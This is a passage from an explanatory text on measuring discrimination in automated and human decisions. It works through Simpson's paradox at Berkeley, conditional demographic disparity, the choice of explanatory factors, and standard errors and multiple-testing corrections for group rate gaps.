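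Even this assumes that the men and women who applied to a given department were equally well qualified. Bickel and colleagues stated this assumption but did not test it, because of the practical difficulties. The comparison also leaves open whether it is fair to hold department constant.

### Simpson's paradox

The overall gap at Berkeley arose because a larger share of men than women applied to departments with high admission rates. Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants, while department F admitted 6%. About half of the men applied to A or B, compared with 7% of the women. Bickel and colleagues compare this to a fishnet with two sizes of mesh. All the fish are the same size, but the females try to get through the small mesh and the males through the large, so only males get through.

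Both facts are necessary to explain the gap. If the departments had been equally hard to get into, it would not have mattered who applied where. If the same share of men and of women had applied to each department, the harder departments would have lowered both groups' admission rates equally.

In *Simpson's paradox*, a comparison changes direction when separate groups are combined. Žliobaitė and colleagues invented a university that is a clearer example than Berkeley. It has two programmes, with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants in total. Medicine accepts 25% of men and 15% of women, and computer science accepts 45% of men and 35% of women, so women's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points lower in both. The table shows how the overall acceptance rates change with the proportion of women who choose medicine. Men's choices mirror women's, so each programme always has 1,000 applicants.

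| Women applying to medicine | Men applying to medicine | Women accepted overall | Men accepted overall | Rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 19% | 41% | +22 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| 25% | 75% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | 31% | 29% | −2 |

Both programmes treat women equally badly in every row. In the last row, women still come out ahead overall because most of them applied to the easier programme. Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation when few women chose the more competitive programme.

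The third row matters more for auditing because in it the university satisfies statistical parity exactly but violates conditional statistical parity in every stratum. An auditor who stopped after finding no overall gap would miss this, so comparing groups within strata is worthwhile even when there is no overall gap.

### Splitting a rate gap into two parts

The first row of that table is the paper's main worked example. The university accepts 41% of men and 19% of women, a gap of 22 points. Some of the gap must come from women's preference for the harder programme, and the rest from unequal treatment within programmes.

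To find out how much, Žliobaitė and colleagues imagine that each programme had accepted men and women at one common rate. Whatever gap would remain is the explained part. They take the common rate to be the plain average of the men's and women's rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The calculation is then:

- men: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36%
- women: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%
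- explained by programme: 36 − 24 = 12 points
- unexplained: 22 − 12 = 10 points

The paper calls the remaining gap "bad discrimination", but "unexplained" is safer, because some other difference between the applicants that nobody recorded or thought to use could also produce it.

The plain average follows from the paper's model of discrimination, in which an admissions officer scores every candidate fairly, adds a fixed bonus to the men's scores, subtracts the same amount from the women's, and accepts everyone above a threshold. The model also assumes that men and women in a programme are equally able. The fraction of men the bonus lifts over the threshold should therefore be about the same as the fraction of women the penalty pushes below it, which puts the fair rate halfway between the two observed rates.

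An alternative is to use each programme's overall acceptance rate, counting men and women together. Medicine accepted 170 of its 1,000 applicants and computer science 430, so the rates would be 17% and 43%. (The paper gives 44% for computer science at one point, but its table shows 70 women and 360 men accepted.) With these pooled rates, the explained part grows to 15.6 points and the unexplained part shrinks to 6.4.

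Žliobaitė and colleagues reject the pooled rates because the bias has already distorted them. Medicine looks more selective than it is, since most of its applicants are women and the officer marked them down. A model that learned to accept 17% of medical applicants would disadvantage women through their choice of programme, even without data on anyone's sex.

Some algebra gives another reason. The unexplained part can always be rewritten as a weighted sum of the rate gaps within strata. When the common rate is the plain average, the weight on each stratum is

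½ × (share of all men who are in the stratum + share of all women who are in it)

These weights add up to 1, so a gap of 10 points in every programme gives an unexplained gap of 10 points. The pooled rates produce weights of 0.32 each for medicine and computer science, which add up to only 0.64. The unexplained gap is therefore 6.4 points, even though every woman at this university faces a gap of at least 10 points.

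The 6.4 points are how much the overall gap would fall if both programmes kept their size and started to accept men and women at equal rates. If medicine has exactly 170 places and computer science 430, the gap would fall from 22 points to 15.6. Under the plain average, medicine would accept 200 people, 30 more than it has room for. Žliobaitė and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of the plain average suits a decision maker who takes everyone above a standard, such as a lender, and that a fixed number of places may be more realistic for a university. The pooled rates may therefore be the better guide to what reform would achieve in their university example.

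One could also take the men's rates as the common ones, or the women's. At the invented university this makes no difference to the split, because the two programmes' rates are 20 points apart for both sexes. In real data it can make a large difference. These are the results for the 14.2-point gap in the six Berkeley departments:

| Common rate in each department | Explained by department (points) | Unexplained (points) |
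|---|---|---|
| Men's rate | 14.3 | −0.1 |
| Pooled rate | 15.6 | −1.4 |
| Plain average | 17.8 | −3.6 |
| Women's rate | 21.3 | −7.1 |

In each case, choice of department explains more than the whole gap, leaving a remainder in women's favour. The remainder ranges from almost nothing to seven points, mainly because of department A. It is an average of the departments' gaps, weighted by where the women applied if the calculation uses the men's rates, and by where the men applied if it uses the women's rates. Department A has much more weight in the second average, because 31% of the men applied there, compared with only 6% of the women.

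Both extremes are correct answers to sensible questions. If every department had admitted women at its rate for men, the women's overall admission rate would have been 30.2% instead of 30.4%, which is the relevant comparison for a complaint that Berkeley mistreated women. If every department had admitted men at its rate for women, the men's overall rate would have been about 52% instead of 45%, which is the relevant comparison for a complaint by men. If a report gives "the unexplained gap" without the common rate used to calculate it, readers can't tell which question it answers.

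### Comparing the summaries

CDD is one of several ways to reduce a table of strata to one figure. Freedman and colleagues instead average the departments' admission rates separately for men and women, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, and get 39% for men and 43% for women. Bickel and colleagues compare the number of women admitted with an expected number, which they calculate by multiplying the number of women who applied to each department by that department's overall admission rate and adding up the results. Across the whole campus, they expected 1,433 women to be admitted and 1,493 were, a surplus of 60.

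The next table shows the results of the three methods for the invented university, the six Berkeley departments, and two imaginary departments that Bickel and colleagues used as a warning.

| | Invented university (2011) | Berkeley, six departments | Bickel and colleagues' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate gap, weighted by size of stratum (points) | +10.0 | −4.3 | −3.5 |
| CDD | +0.089 | −0.019 | −0.021 |
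| Women admitted, compared with the number expected | 32 fewer | 15 more | the same |

The imaginary departments in the last column are "machismatics" and "social warfare". In machismatics, 400 men and 200 women apply, and it admits 250 men and 50 women. In social warfare, 150 men and 450 women apply, and it admits 200 women and no men. Each department discriminates flagrantly, but the shortfall of 50 women in machismatics cancels the surplus of 50 in social warfare. The CDD is −0.021, almost the same as Berkeley's.

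An auditor cannot distinguish these two universities using any average that lets positive and negative gaps offset each other. The auditor can detect the difference by also averaging the share gaps without their signs, which gives 0.04 for the Berkeley departments and 0.35 for the imaginary ones. A table of the strata would show the difference even more clearly.

Even when no gaps cancel out, the size of a CDD is hard to interpret because, like the share gap, it depends on group size and the overall acceptance rate. At the invented university, women's acceptance rate is 10 points below men's in both programmes, but the share gap is 0.113 in medicine and 0.065 in computer science. At Berkeley, department B's rate gap is more than four times department F's, but its share gap is only a fifth of F's.

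A related problem arises at Oak Bank, where male and female applicants have identical payment records, so the records explain none of the gap. The rate gap is correctly 20 points both before and after applicants are divided into strata, but the overall share gap is 0.20, while the CDD is 0.24. Someone who compared those two figures to find out how much of the disparity the records explained would wrongly conclude that the women had better records and that allowing for this increased the disparity. The average rate gap avoids this error and is easier to explain to a layperson, but it shows less about the makeup of the refused group, which European courts have tended to look at.

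Averaging still makes sense because, among many strata, a few will show large gaps by chance. Bickel and colleagues found a gap in their worst department for women that chance alone would produce in a randomly picked department only 0.069% of the time. But they had picked this department because it was the worst of 85, and chance would make the worst of 85 look at least that bad about 5.7% of the time. Wachter and colleagues sensibly recommend examining a stratum on its own if there was reason to suspect it before anyone saw the figures, and otherwise relying on the aggregate.

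### Evidence for a judge

Wachter and colleagues first define conditional demographic disparity as a test, which a decision maker fails if a group has a positive share gap in any stratum. For the courts, they instead recommend a measure of the disparity's size, with no pass-fail threshold.

A test that required exactly equal rates would be unworkable. Department B admitted 63.0% of its male applicants, but it could not have matched that rate among its 25 female applicants, because admitting 15 would give 60% and admitting 16 would give 64%. Nearly every real dataset would fail in some stratum. A significance test allows for chance, but a company that makes millions of decisions will have statistically significant gaps that are too small to matter. Wachter and colleagues compare this with medicine, where a treatment can have a real effect that is of no use to patients. They therefore prefer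 descriptive figures to significance tests, partly because they hope to avoid a "battle of numbers".

Wachter and colleagues mainly argue that courts and regulators, rather than programmers, should decide how much disparity is too much. European law sets no fixed threshold, so judges weigh the harm, the number of people affected and the purpose of the system. They also decide which factors it is reasonable to hold constant. Programmers who built a threshold into their software would be setting the limit themselves, without the democratic legitimacy of a court or regulator. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that the CDD cannot show whether a disparity is illegal or justified.

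They also want companies to calculate it routinely. People filtered out by a hiring program may never find out, let alone suspect discrimination, so relying on victims' complaints will miss many cases. Regular figures could serve as an early warning. The figures would also give both sides in a lawsuit the same evidence, which would help claimants who cannot afford to produce their own.

The Berkeley admissions data support part of this argument. Women were 46% of the applicants the six departments rejected, so a court applying the negative dominance test would have found nothing to investigate. The overall share gap would have prompted an inquiry, and the university could have answered it with the figures by department.

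Wachter and colleagues also argue that conditional parity fits the standard the Court of Justice has set for comparing groups. They prove that any decisions which satisfy it can be described as the result of dividing each stratum by group, ranking the people in each part by some appropriate criterion, and accepting the same top percentage from each part. The proof is sound, but much of the argument depends on the criterion being appropriate, which conditional parity doesn't guarantee. A bank could rank men by their savings and women by drawing lots, and still satisfy conditional parity if it accepted the same percentage of men and women in each stratum.

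The proposal makes a stronger case for routine, comparable evidence than for this particular number, whose size is a poor guide to how differently the groups fared. Wachter and colleagues partly guard against this by reporting four percentages instead of one difference. For Berkeley these are men's and women's average shares of the admitted (58% and 42%) and of the refused (60% and 40%). But a reader could not tell from those four figures that department A accounts for almost the whole result, or rule out a university like the one with departments of machismatics and social warfare. The counts by department fill six lines, which a judge could read in a minute.

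With hundreds of strata, someone has to summarize the results. Wachter and colleagues concede that, unless regulators intervene, probably only the companies that run automated systems will have the data and expertise to do so. Those companies would then also be the first to propose the strata, and that choice can reverse the direction of the measured gap, as dividing Berkeley's applicants by department did.

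## Choosing which factors may explain a gap

Each comparison in the last section held something constant, such as missed payments or university department, and a different choice would have given a different figure. If nothing is held constant, the test is plain statistical parity. If every fact the bank uses is held constant, any rule that ignores group will pass, because it treats applicants who match on all those facts the same. A bank that lent only to people over 180 centimetres tall would pass even though it would lend to very few women, since women and men of the same height would have the same chance of a loan.

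*An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) calls a feature exempt if a decision may use it even when doing so disadvantages a group. It requires a measure of the remaining discrimination to equal zero when every feature is exempt. Some exemptions are easy to defend. The US Equal Pay Act allows differences in pay that merit or seniority explains, and a fire department may test whether applicants can lift a given weight, because firefighters may have to carry people out of a burning building. Most files contain a few factors like these and a larger number whose exemption is doubtful.

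### Leaving out a factor that matters

*Omitted-variable bias* arises when a comparison leaves out a relevant factor that affects the decision and differs between groups. Suppose a bank considers both payment records and debts, but the auditor's file has only payment records. Among applicants with clean records, 40 of 100 women and 70 of 100 men have low debts. The bank lends to 80% of people with low debts and 30% of people with high debts, whatever their sex. It therefore lends to 50 of the women (32 + 18) and 65 of the men (56 + 9). The auditor finds a 15-point gap among people with the same payment record and may wrongly conclude that the bank treats women worse.

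Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) argue in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that this problem usually occurs, because nobody can record everything a decision maker considered.

Leaving out a factor can also hide discrimination. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, a company shows an advertisement for expensive housing to white people with incomes above a threshold and to black people with incomes below it. If half of each group is above the threshold, both groups see the advertisement at the same overall rate. Holding income constant shows that, among people who can afford the housing, every white person sees the advertisement and no black person does. The CDD would still be zero, because the gap among poorer people is just as large in the other direction.

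### Including a factor that should not count

The opposite mistake is to hold constant a factor that does not justify the difference. The legal scholar Ian Ayres called this *included-variable bias*. His example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court set out the doctrine of disparate impact. From 1955 the company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black workers. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well.

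Suppose an auditor holds diplomas constant at a company where 60 of 100 white workers and 20 of 100 black workers have diplomas. The company promotes half of the people with diplomas and nobody else.

| | White workers promoted | Black workers promoted |
|---|---|---|
| With a diploma | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Without a diploma | 0 of 40 | 0 of 80 |
| Everyone | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

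The 20-point gap disappears within the strata, so the diploma explains all of it. But the complaint was about the diploma requirement, and showing that the company produced the gap through that requirement does not justify the gap.

An auditor who adds factors to avoid the first error therefore runs a greater risk of the second. Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk (frisks divided by stops without one) were about 1.7 times as high for black and Hispanic people as for white people. When Jung and colleagues held constant everything officers had recorded before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2.

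These two ratios address different complaints. An auditor who wants to know whether officers reacted to race itself should hold constant as much as possible of what they saw, while one who wants to know whether frisks burdened minorities without good reason should hold constant only what gives a good reason to frisk somebody. Jung and colleagues showed the difference using simulated officers designed to ignore race. With all the recorded factors held constant, the simulated frisk rates were about equal across racial groups. But among people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for black pedestrians as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. The simulated officers were responding to circumstances that were more common in stops of minorities but did not make a weapon correspondingly more likely. To compare people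 who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, an auditor needs data on outcomes as well as decisions.

### Paths from group to decision

A causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, shows what a comparison loses when the auditor holds a factor constant. Group and decision can be connected in three ways:

- **group → decision.** A manager marks black workers down because they are black.
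- **group → factor → decision.** Black workers have had less access to schooling, so fewer have diplomas, and the company promotes only people with diplomas.
- **group ← common cause → decision.** Something else affects both which group people belong to and what they receive.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, describe an invented society in which education is a common cause, affecting both religious belief and hiring. Education makes people less religious, and a company hires only highly educated people, so it hires fewer believers without ever considering religion. Tests that look only for effects of religion on hiring will find nothing, because religion has no effect.

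Holding a factor constant blocks the path that runs through it. At Duke Power, holding the diploma constant would be right for testing whether managers treated black and white diploma holders alike. If the question were whether the diploma requirement was fair, it would remove the discrimination under investigation from the measured gap. The diagram shows the consequence of each choice, but not which paths are acceptable.

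Holding a factor constant can even create a gap. Suppose 100 boys and 100 girls apply for a scholarship, 50 of each pass the exam, and the committee gives a scholarship to everyone who passes. A selective school had earlier admitted the 50 boys and 50 girls who went on to pass, along with 25 boys who went on to fail. Among that school's pupils, 67% of boys and 100% of girls win scholarships. At other schools, nobody does. An auditor who held school constant would wrongly conclude that the committee favoured girls. The committee looked only at exam results, but the school had discriminated against girls by admitting some boys who would fail and no such girls.

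Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure calculated only from observed data can meet all their requirements. One requirement is that the measure be zero whenever a person's group has no causal influence on the decision, and the scholarship example shows how a comparison within strata can fail it. The auditor therefore needs some knowledge of how the factors arose. Race poses a further difficulty because, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard, and may be impossible, to define rigorously what it means for a largely immutable trait to cause a decision.

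### Stand-ins for the group

Some factors largely reveal which group a person belongs to. The Adult dataset of American census records, which Žliobaitė and colleagues used, has a "relationship" field whose values include "wife" and "husband". When they treated this field as explanatory, it accounted for a large part of the income gap between men and women. Race accounted for none of it, because race and sex are almost unrelated. The researchers considered working hours and age reasonable explanations, but thought "wife" and "husband" clearly carried information about gender.

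Conditioning on a stand-in for a protected trait can lower the CDD without any change in how a bank treats people. Suppose a bank lends to 30% of women and 60% of men, whether or not they are married.

| | Women given loans | Men given loans |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 18 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Single | 12 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

If the auditor divides applicants into married and single, the CDD is 0.30. If the file instead lists them as "wife", "husband" or "single", each married stratum contains only one sex. Women's share is 100% among wives and 0% among husbands, whether or not they got loans, so neither stratum shows a gap. Only the single applicants still show a gap, and the CDD drops to 0.12. An auditor should therefore report how many people are in strata that contain both groups.

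British courts treat an exact stand-in for a protected characteristic as equivalent to the characteristic itself, as Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) explain in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*. For example, a rule based on the state retirement age was a rule based on sex when that age differed for men and women, and a rule based on pregnancy is also a rule based on sex. Such a rule can count as direct discrimination, which generally has no justification defence in British law.

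Most stand-ins are inexact and also carry useful information. A postcode may indicate an applicant's race, but it also indicates the risk of flooding. Sargeant and Magnusson would therefore let a home insurer use it, but they would not let a university do so, because where applicants live has no bearing on their merit. In *redlining*, lenders refused mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. An auditor who held neighbourhood constant would find no racial gap, because the lenders based their refusals on neighbourhood.

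As a compromise in such cases, Ayres proposed including the doubtful factor but capping how much of the gap it may explain. Jung and colleagues point out that any particular cap is hard to defend.

### Factors that carry earlier injustice

Other factors describe something real about a person but partly reflect past mistreatment. Arrest records are the usual example because, as Makhlouf and colleagues note, heavier policing of minorities increases how often they are arrested.

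Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups have committed an offence. The police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in one group and a quarter of those in the other, so 30% of the first group and 10% of the second have arrest records. A court then detains 80% of defendants with a record and 20% of those without one, which means it detains 38% of the first group and 26% of the second. Holding arrest records constant removes the whole 12-point gap, even though both groups offended at the same rate. The court may have treated everyone with the same record alike, but the groups' records differ because of unequal policing, and the comparison misses its effect on who is detained.

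Discrimination can also affect qualifications. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), people decide how much to invest in their skills partly based on how they expect employers to treat them. A woman who expects an industry to turn her down has less reason to train for it. If she doesn't train, she really is less qualified than a male applicant who did, but discrimination is part of the reason.

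A factor's unjust history isn't enough to show that an auditor should exclude it. Low income may result from injustice, but it still affects whether a loan would help or harm the borrower. Whether the lender or someone else should bear the cost of correcting the injustice depends on a theory of which inequalities are unjust. The auditor can at least show how much of the gap depends on the disputed factor.

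### Factors the decision maker controls

A bank has more opportunity to hide a gap when its own staff produce the factor used to explain it. Similarly, an employer could put women in lower job grades and then point out that it pays everyone in the same grade equally.

This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. As the last section noted, a model trained on a biased admissions officer's decisions can penalise women through their choice of programme, even without data on sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues simulated this with two programmes that were equally hard to enter, so programme predicted acceptance only because of the officer's bias. The model used only programme and test score, and men and women had similar scores, so an auditor who compared men and women within each programme would find no gap. Žliobaitė and colleagues' method for separating explained from unexplained gaps assumes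 that the original data contain no hidden discrimination of this kind.

Even when every factor is legitimate, someone can choose among them dishonestly. Ten optional factors can be combined in 1,024 ways, and a company that tries them all can publish the one with the smallest gap. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that conditional statistical parity gives decision makers a way to game the result. The choice can also determine whether a court sees evidence of discrimination. *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, in the Harvard Law Record, describes a loan analysis Ayres presented in which leaving out disputed variables increased one estimate of the disadvantage to Hispanic borrowers by more than 400%. The t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, rose from 1.54 to 7.62. Statisticians usually want a value of at least about 2 before they rule out chance.

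### Who decides

Žliobaitė and colleagues see no objective truth about which explanation is more reasonable, and they leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field. Makhlouf and colleagues agree. Experts can say whether missed payments predict default, but their expertise does not settle whether a bank may rely on a factor that predicts default because of past discrimination.

In Europe, courts ultimately decide which factors may justify a gap. A company must show that its practice serves a legitimate interest and is necessary and proportionate, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell explain in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. Most systems never come before a judge, however, so the developers' initial choice of factors is usually final.

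Sargeant and Magnusson, working from British law, propose a more definite standard. On their account a factor is legitimate if it belongs to the true process that produces the outcome. Income belongs to the process that produces loan defaults. Hair length does not, even if it is correlated with default because it is correlated with sex. They then ask whether a model's mistakes fall equally on different groups. Let ε be the probability the model gives a person minus that person's true probability. *Conditional estimation parity* requires that

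average ε in group a and stratum l = average ε in stratum l, for every a and l

Suppose a model predicts that, among applicants with clean payment records, the risk of default is 12% for those under 25 and 8% for those who are older. If those are the true risks, the predictions violate conditional statistical parity but satisfy conditional estimation parity. If the true risk for the younger applicants is 9%, the model overstates their risk by three percentage points and violates both. When the groups have the same true risk within each stratum, predictions that satisfy one condition also satisfy the other.

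They apply this to a decision by Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. A bank had refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, first language, age and place of residence. The bank did not ask about income. The system scored women above men and Swedish speakers above Finnish speakers, and the man would have got the credit if he had been a woman. The Tribunal accepted that the bank could assess creditworthiness but said that it should have looked at the man's own income, assets and credit history. It prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine to enforce the order.

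The proposal explains well why the bank was wrong to judge a man by other people's debts. It is less useful to someone with a file of decisions, because nobody observes true probabilities. In the Finnish case, Sargeant and Magnusson rely instead on the Tribunal's conclusion that there should be no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the language groups. That conclusion rested on fundamental rights as well as on evidence about repayment. The problem is clearer in the case of sex. European law forbids using sex to price insurance and similar services even where it predicts risk, and Sargeant and Magnusson interpret the Tribunal as saying that sex should not be part of the true process. But a tribunal cannot change what in fact makes people default. It is clearer to ask separately whether a factor is relevant and whether the law permits its use, as the Tribunal did when it examined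 the bank's variables.

### Measures that preserve existing inequality

A special case of choosing a factor is to hold constant the very thing a model is supposed to predict. Programmers train a model on examples with known answers, called labels, such as whether a past applicant was hired. *Equalized odds*, a popular fairness condition, requires that

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y) for every y and every a

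where Y is the label. This is conditional statistical parity with the label as the only legitimate factor.

Wachter and colleagues object that the label may result from discrimination. Suppose a manager hired 40 of 100 men and 10 of 100 equally qualified women. If these decisions are the labels, a model that copies them exactly has an error rate of zero for both men and women, so it satisfies equalized odds. Wachter and colleagues call a measure *bias preserving* if a model that reproduces its labels perfectly is certain to satisfy it, and *bias transforming* if not. They classify 13 of 20 measures from a 2018 review as bias preserving. Statistical parity and conditional statistical parity are bias transforming.

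Wachter and colleagues illustrate the danger with the algorithm that the English exams regulator used in 2020 to replace cancelled school exams. It fitted each school's grades to its past results, so strong pupils at weak schools received lower marks than they deserved. The algorithm still worked well when judged by its agreement with the past. Wachter and colleagues argue that using a bias-preserving measure to make decisions needs justification wherever there is a history of inequality and the law aims at *substantive equality*, which means correcting unequal starting points as well as applying the same rules to everybody. They accept both kinds of measure for diagnosing a problem.

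One reply is that some labels reflect prejudice more directly than others. A manager's past hiring decisions reflect the manager's prejudices, but whether a borrower repaid a loan is a fact, even if an unjust society made repayment less likely. Wachter and colleagues concede that enforcing equal lending rates could bankrupt people who cannot repay and so make inequality worse. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that enforcing conditional statistical parity where groups really differ in risk could harm the group it is meant to protect.

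A stronger reply is that conditional statistical parity can also preserve inequality. If Duke Power had promoted everyone with a diploma and nobody else, a model that copied its decisions would satisfy conditional parity with diplomas held constant. The same holds whenever the chosen factors fully determine the labels. Whether the measure preserves the effects of past discrimination therefore depends on the factors, not on how the measure is classified. Wachter and colleagues recognise that developers may deliberately choose favourable factors. They answer that the choice is at least explicit, so regulators and the people affected can challenge it if the company publishes it. Once published, an explicit choice is a real advantage over equalized odds, where the factor is built into the definition.

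### Showing how the gap moves

An auditor cannot remove the disagreement about factors, but can make it hard to exploit:

1. Before comparing any decisions by group, list the candidate factors. For each, write down why it should count, what evidence connects it to the purpose of the decision, who produces it, and why it might differ between groups.
2. Mark each factor as accepted, disputed or excluded, and give the list a date so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results.
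3. Report the gap with nothing held constant, then with the accepted factors, then with each disputed factor added.
4. Where a factor changes the gap a lot, investigate that factor.

Suppose a bank has 100 female and 100 male applicants. The auditor accepts payment records as legitimate but considers it disputed whether the rating that branch staff give each applicant is legitimate.

| Held constant | Average rate gap, men minus women (points) |
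|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Payment record | 15.6 |
| Payment record and staff rating | 0 |

The full table shows that payment records explain little of the gap and the rating explains nearly all of it. If the bank published only the last row, it would appear to treat women and men alike. But among applicants with clean records, the staff gave a high rating to 45 of 60 men (75%) and 20 of 50 women (40%). The auditor should treat the rating as a decision in its own right and ask the staff what they based it on.

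## Estimating the gaps from real records

In the last example, branch staff gave a high rating to 45 of the 60 men and 20 of the 50 women with clean payment records. The gap among those 110 people is exactly 35 percentage points, but the staff might not rate the next 110 the same way, because a few borderline cases could have gone either way.

### How much of a gap could be luck

The *standard error* of a gap measures how much the gap would vary from one batch of applicants to the next if the decision makers' habits stayed the same. For a rate gap between groups a and b it is

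SE = √( r_a(1 − r_a)/n_a + r_b(1 − r_b)/n_b )

where r is a group's acceptance rate and n is its number of applicants. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true gap in about 95 batches out of 100. For the staff ratings the standard error is 8.9 points and the interval runs from 18 to 52 points, so luck is a poor explanation.

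Two of the Berkeley departments show how much the number of applicants matters.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Women admitted | 89 of 108 (82.4%) | 17 of 25 (68.0%) |
| Men admitted | 512 of 825 (62.1%) | 353 of 560 (63.0%) |
| Rate gap, women minus men (points) | 20.3 | 5.0 |
| Standard error (points) | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| 95% interval (points) | 12 to 28 | −14 to 24 |

Department B's figures are compatible with a large advantage for women, a large advantage for men, or no advantage. Almost all of the uncertainty arises because only 25 women applied. With the same number of men, more than 900 women would have had to apply for the margin of error to fall to five points.

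The 20-point gap between men's and women's admission rates in department A of the Berkeley table needs an explanation other than luck, whether that is favouritism or better-qualified female applicants. If A had admitted men and women at the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would arise about once in 30,000 times, or about once in 5,000 after allowing for A having the largest gap of six departments. Wachter and colleagues say instead that the largest fluctuations occur in A, where few women applied, and that such fluctuations are "expected by chance". Chance is a fair explanation for the gap in department B, though not for the one in A.

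### Pooling the strata

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, give a standard error for the average rate gap across strata:

SE of the average = √( Σ (n_l / n)² × (SE in stratum l)² )

For the six Berkeley departments, the average gap is 4.3 points in women's favour, with an interval from 0.7 to 7.9. Department B has 13% of the applicants but contributes nearly half of the variance.

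Statisticians often use the *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test* instead, which dates from the 1950s. It works as follows:

1. In each stratum, calculate how many women would get in if they had the stratum's overall acceptance rate.
2. Subtract this from the number who did get in, and add up the differences across strata.
3. Square the total and divide it by the variance it would have if each stratum had picked the same number of successful applicants at random. In a stratum with n people, that variance is (women × men × accepted × refused) / (n²(n − 1)).

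If sex made no difference within strata, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. At Berkeley, department A admitted 19.4 more women than expected, but shortfalls in C and E reduce the total excess across departments to 15.4. The test statistic is 1.52, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

The average rate gap therefore looks hard to attribute to luck, but the test result is not unusual. The results differ because the two methods weight the departments differently. The average weights each department by its number of applicants, which gives A 21% of the weight. The test in effect weights each department by (women × men) / (women + men), which favours departments with many applicants of both sexes. Using the test's weights reduces A's share to 11% and the average gap to 1.8 points.

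The test works best when the gaps all point the same way. For the imaginary departments of machismatics and social warfare, where large biases in opposite directions cancel out, the test statistic is exactly zero. The test is usually accompanied by an estimate of a single odds ratio, which assumes that being a woman multiplies the odds of admission by the same amount in every department. That assumption is false at Berkeley, where women's odds of admission were 2.9 times men's in department A and between 0.8 and 1.3 times men's in the other five departments.

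A detectable gap may also be tiny. Suppose a lender has a million applicants of each sex and accepts 50.2% of the men and 50.0% of the women. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 times, but it affects only two women in every thousand. Department B, on the other hand, could have had a gap of 15 points without any test detecting it. Reporting the interval, rather than just whether a test found a gap, lets readers see both problems.

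### False alarms

A test at the 5% level will raise a false alarm in about one in 20 fair strata. If a university had 85 departments, all fair, testing each one would produce about four false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one would be 99%.

The problem is much worse for an auditor who searches every combination of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no facts about applicants define 59,048 subgroups, because for each fact, a subgroup can require a yes, require a no, or accept either. Even if the bank were fair and every subgroup large enough to test, about 2,950 of them would appear to show bias. Wachter and colleagues warn against this kind of search for that reason.

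The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 85 departments, a gap counts only if chance would produce it less than once in 1,700 times. The gap in Berkeley's department A easily meets this threshold. But department B would have needed a gap of about 33 points, so the correction makes serious bias in small departments almost impossible to detect. Testing only the few departments already under suspicion avoids much of this problem, because the auditor divides by a smaller number.

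### Strata with few people, or only one group

Ten yes-or-no factors divide 10,000 applicants into 1,024 strata of about ten people each. With five women and five men in a stratum, and acceptance rates near 50%, the margin of error for the gap is about 62 points. The formula for the standard error also becomes unreliable. If a bank accepts all three women in a stratum, the women's part of the formula is zero, even though three cases leave their true acceptance rate very uncertain. Continuous factors such as income make the strata even smaller, since hardly any two applicants have exactly the same income.

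*Binning* groups similar values, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues did with prior convictions. It assumes that differences within a bin don't matter. Suppose a bin covers incomes from £20,000 to £40,000. The bank lends to 40% of applicants in the lower half of the bin and 60% in the upper half, whatever their sex. If 70 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men are in the lower half, the bank lends to 46% of the women and 54% of the men. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the width of the bin. Narrower bins would reduce it, but each would contain fewer people.

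*Matching* compares each woman with the man whose record is closest to hers. It assumes that the remaining differences within pairs are unimportant, and the auditor must decide how close a match has to be. *Regression* fits an equation that predicts decisions from group and the legitimate factors, and takes the coefficient on group as the gap. It uses everyone in the file, but it assumes that the equation has the right form. Gaebler and colleagues treat regression as an approximation to the comparison within strata, so it has the same problems with omitted factors.

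The methods differ most when a stratum contains only one group, as the "wives" and "husbands" strata did, so that no rate gap can be calculated for it. Statisticians say such a stratum lacks *overlap*. Gaebler and colleagues suggest analyzing only the strata that contain both groups, but warn that the result may be quite different from the figure for everyone.

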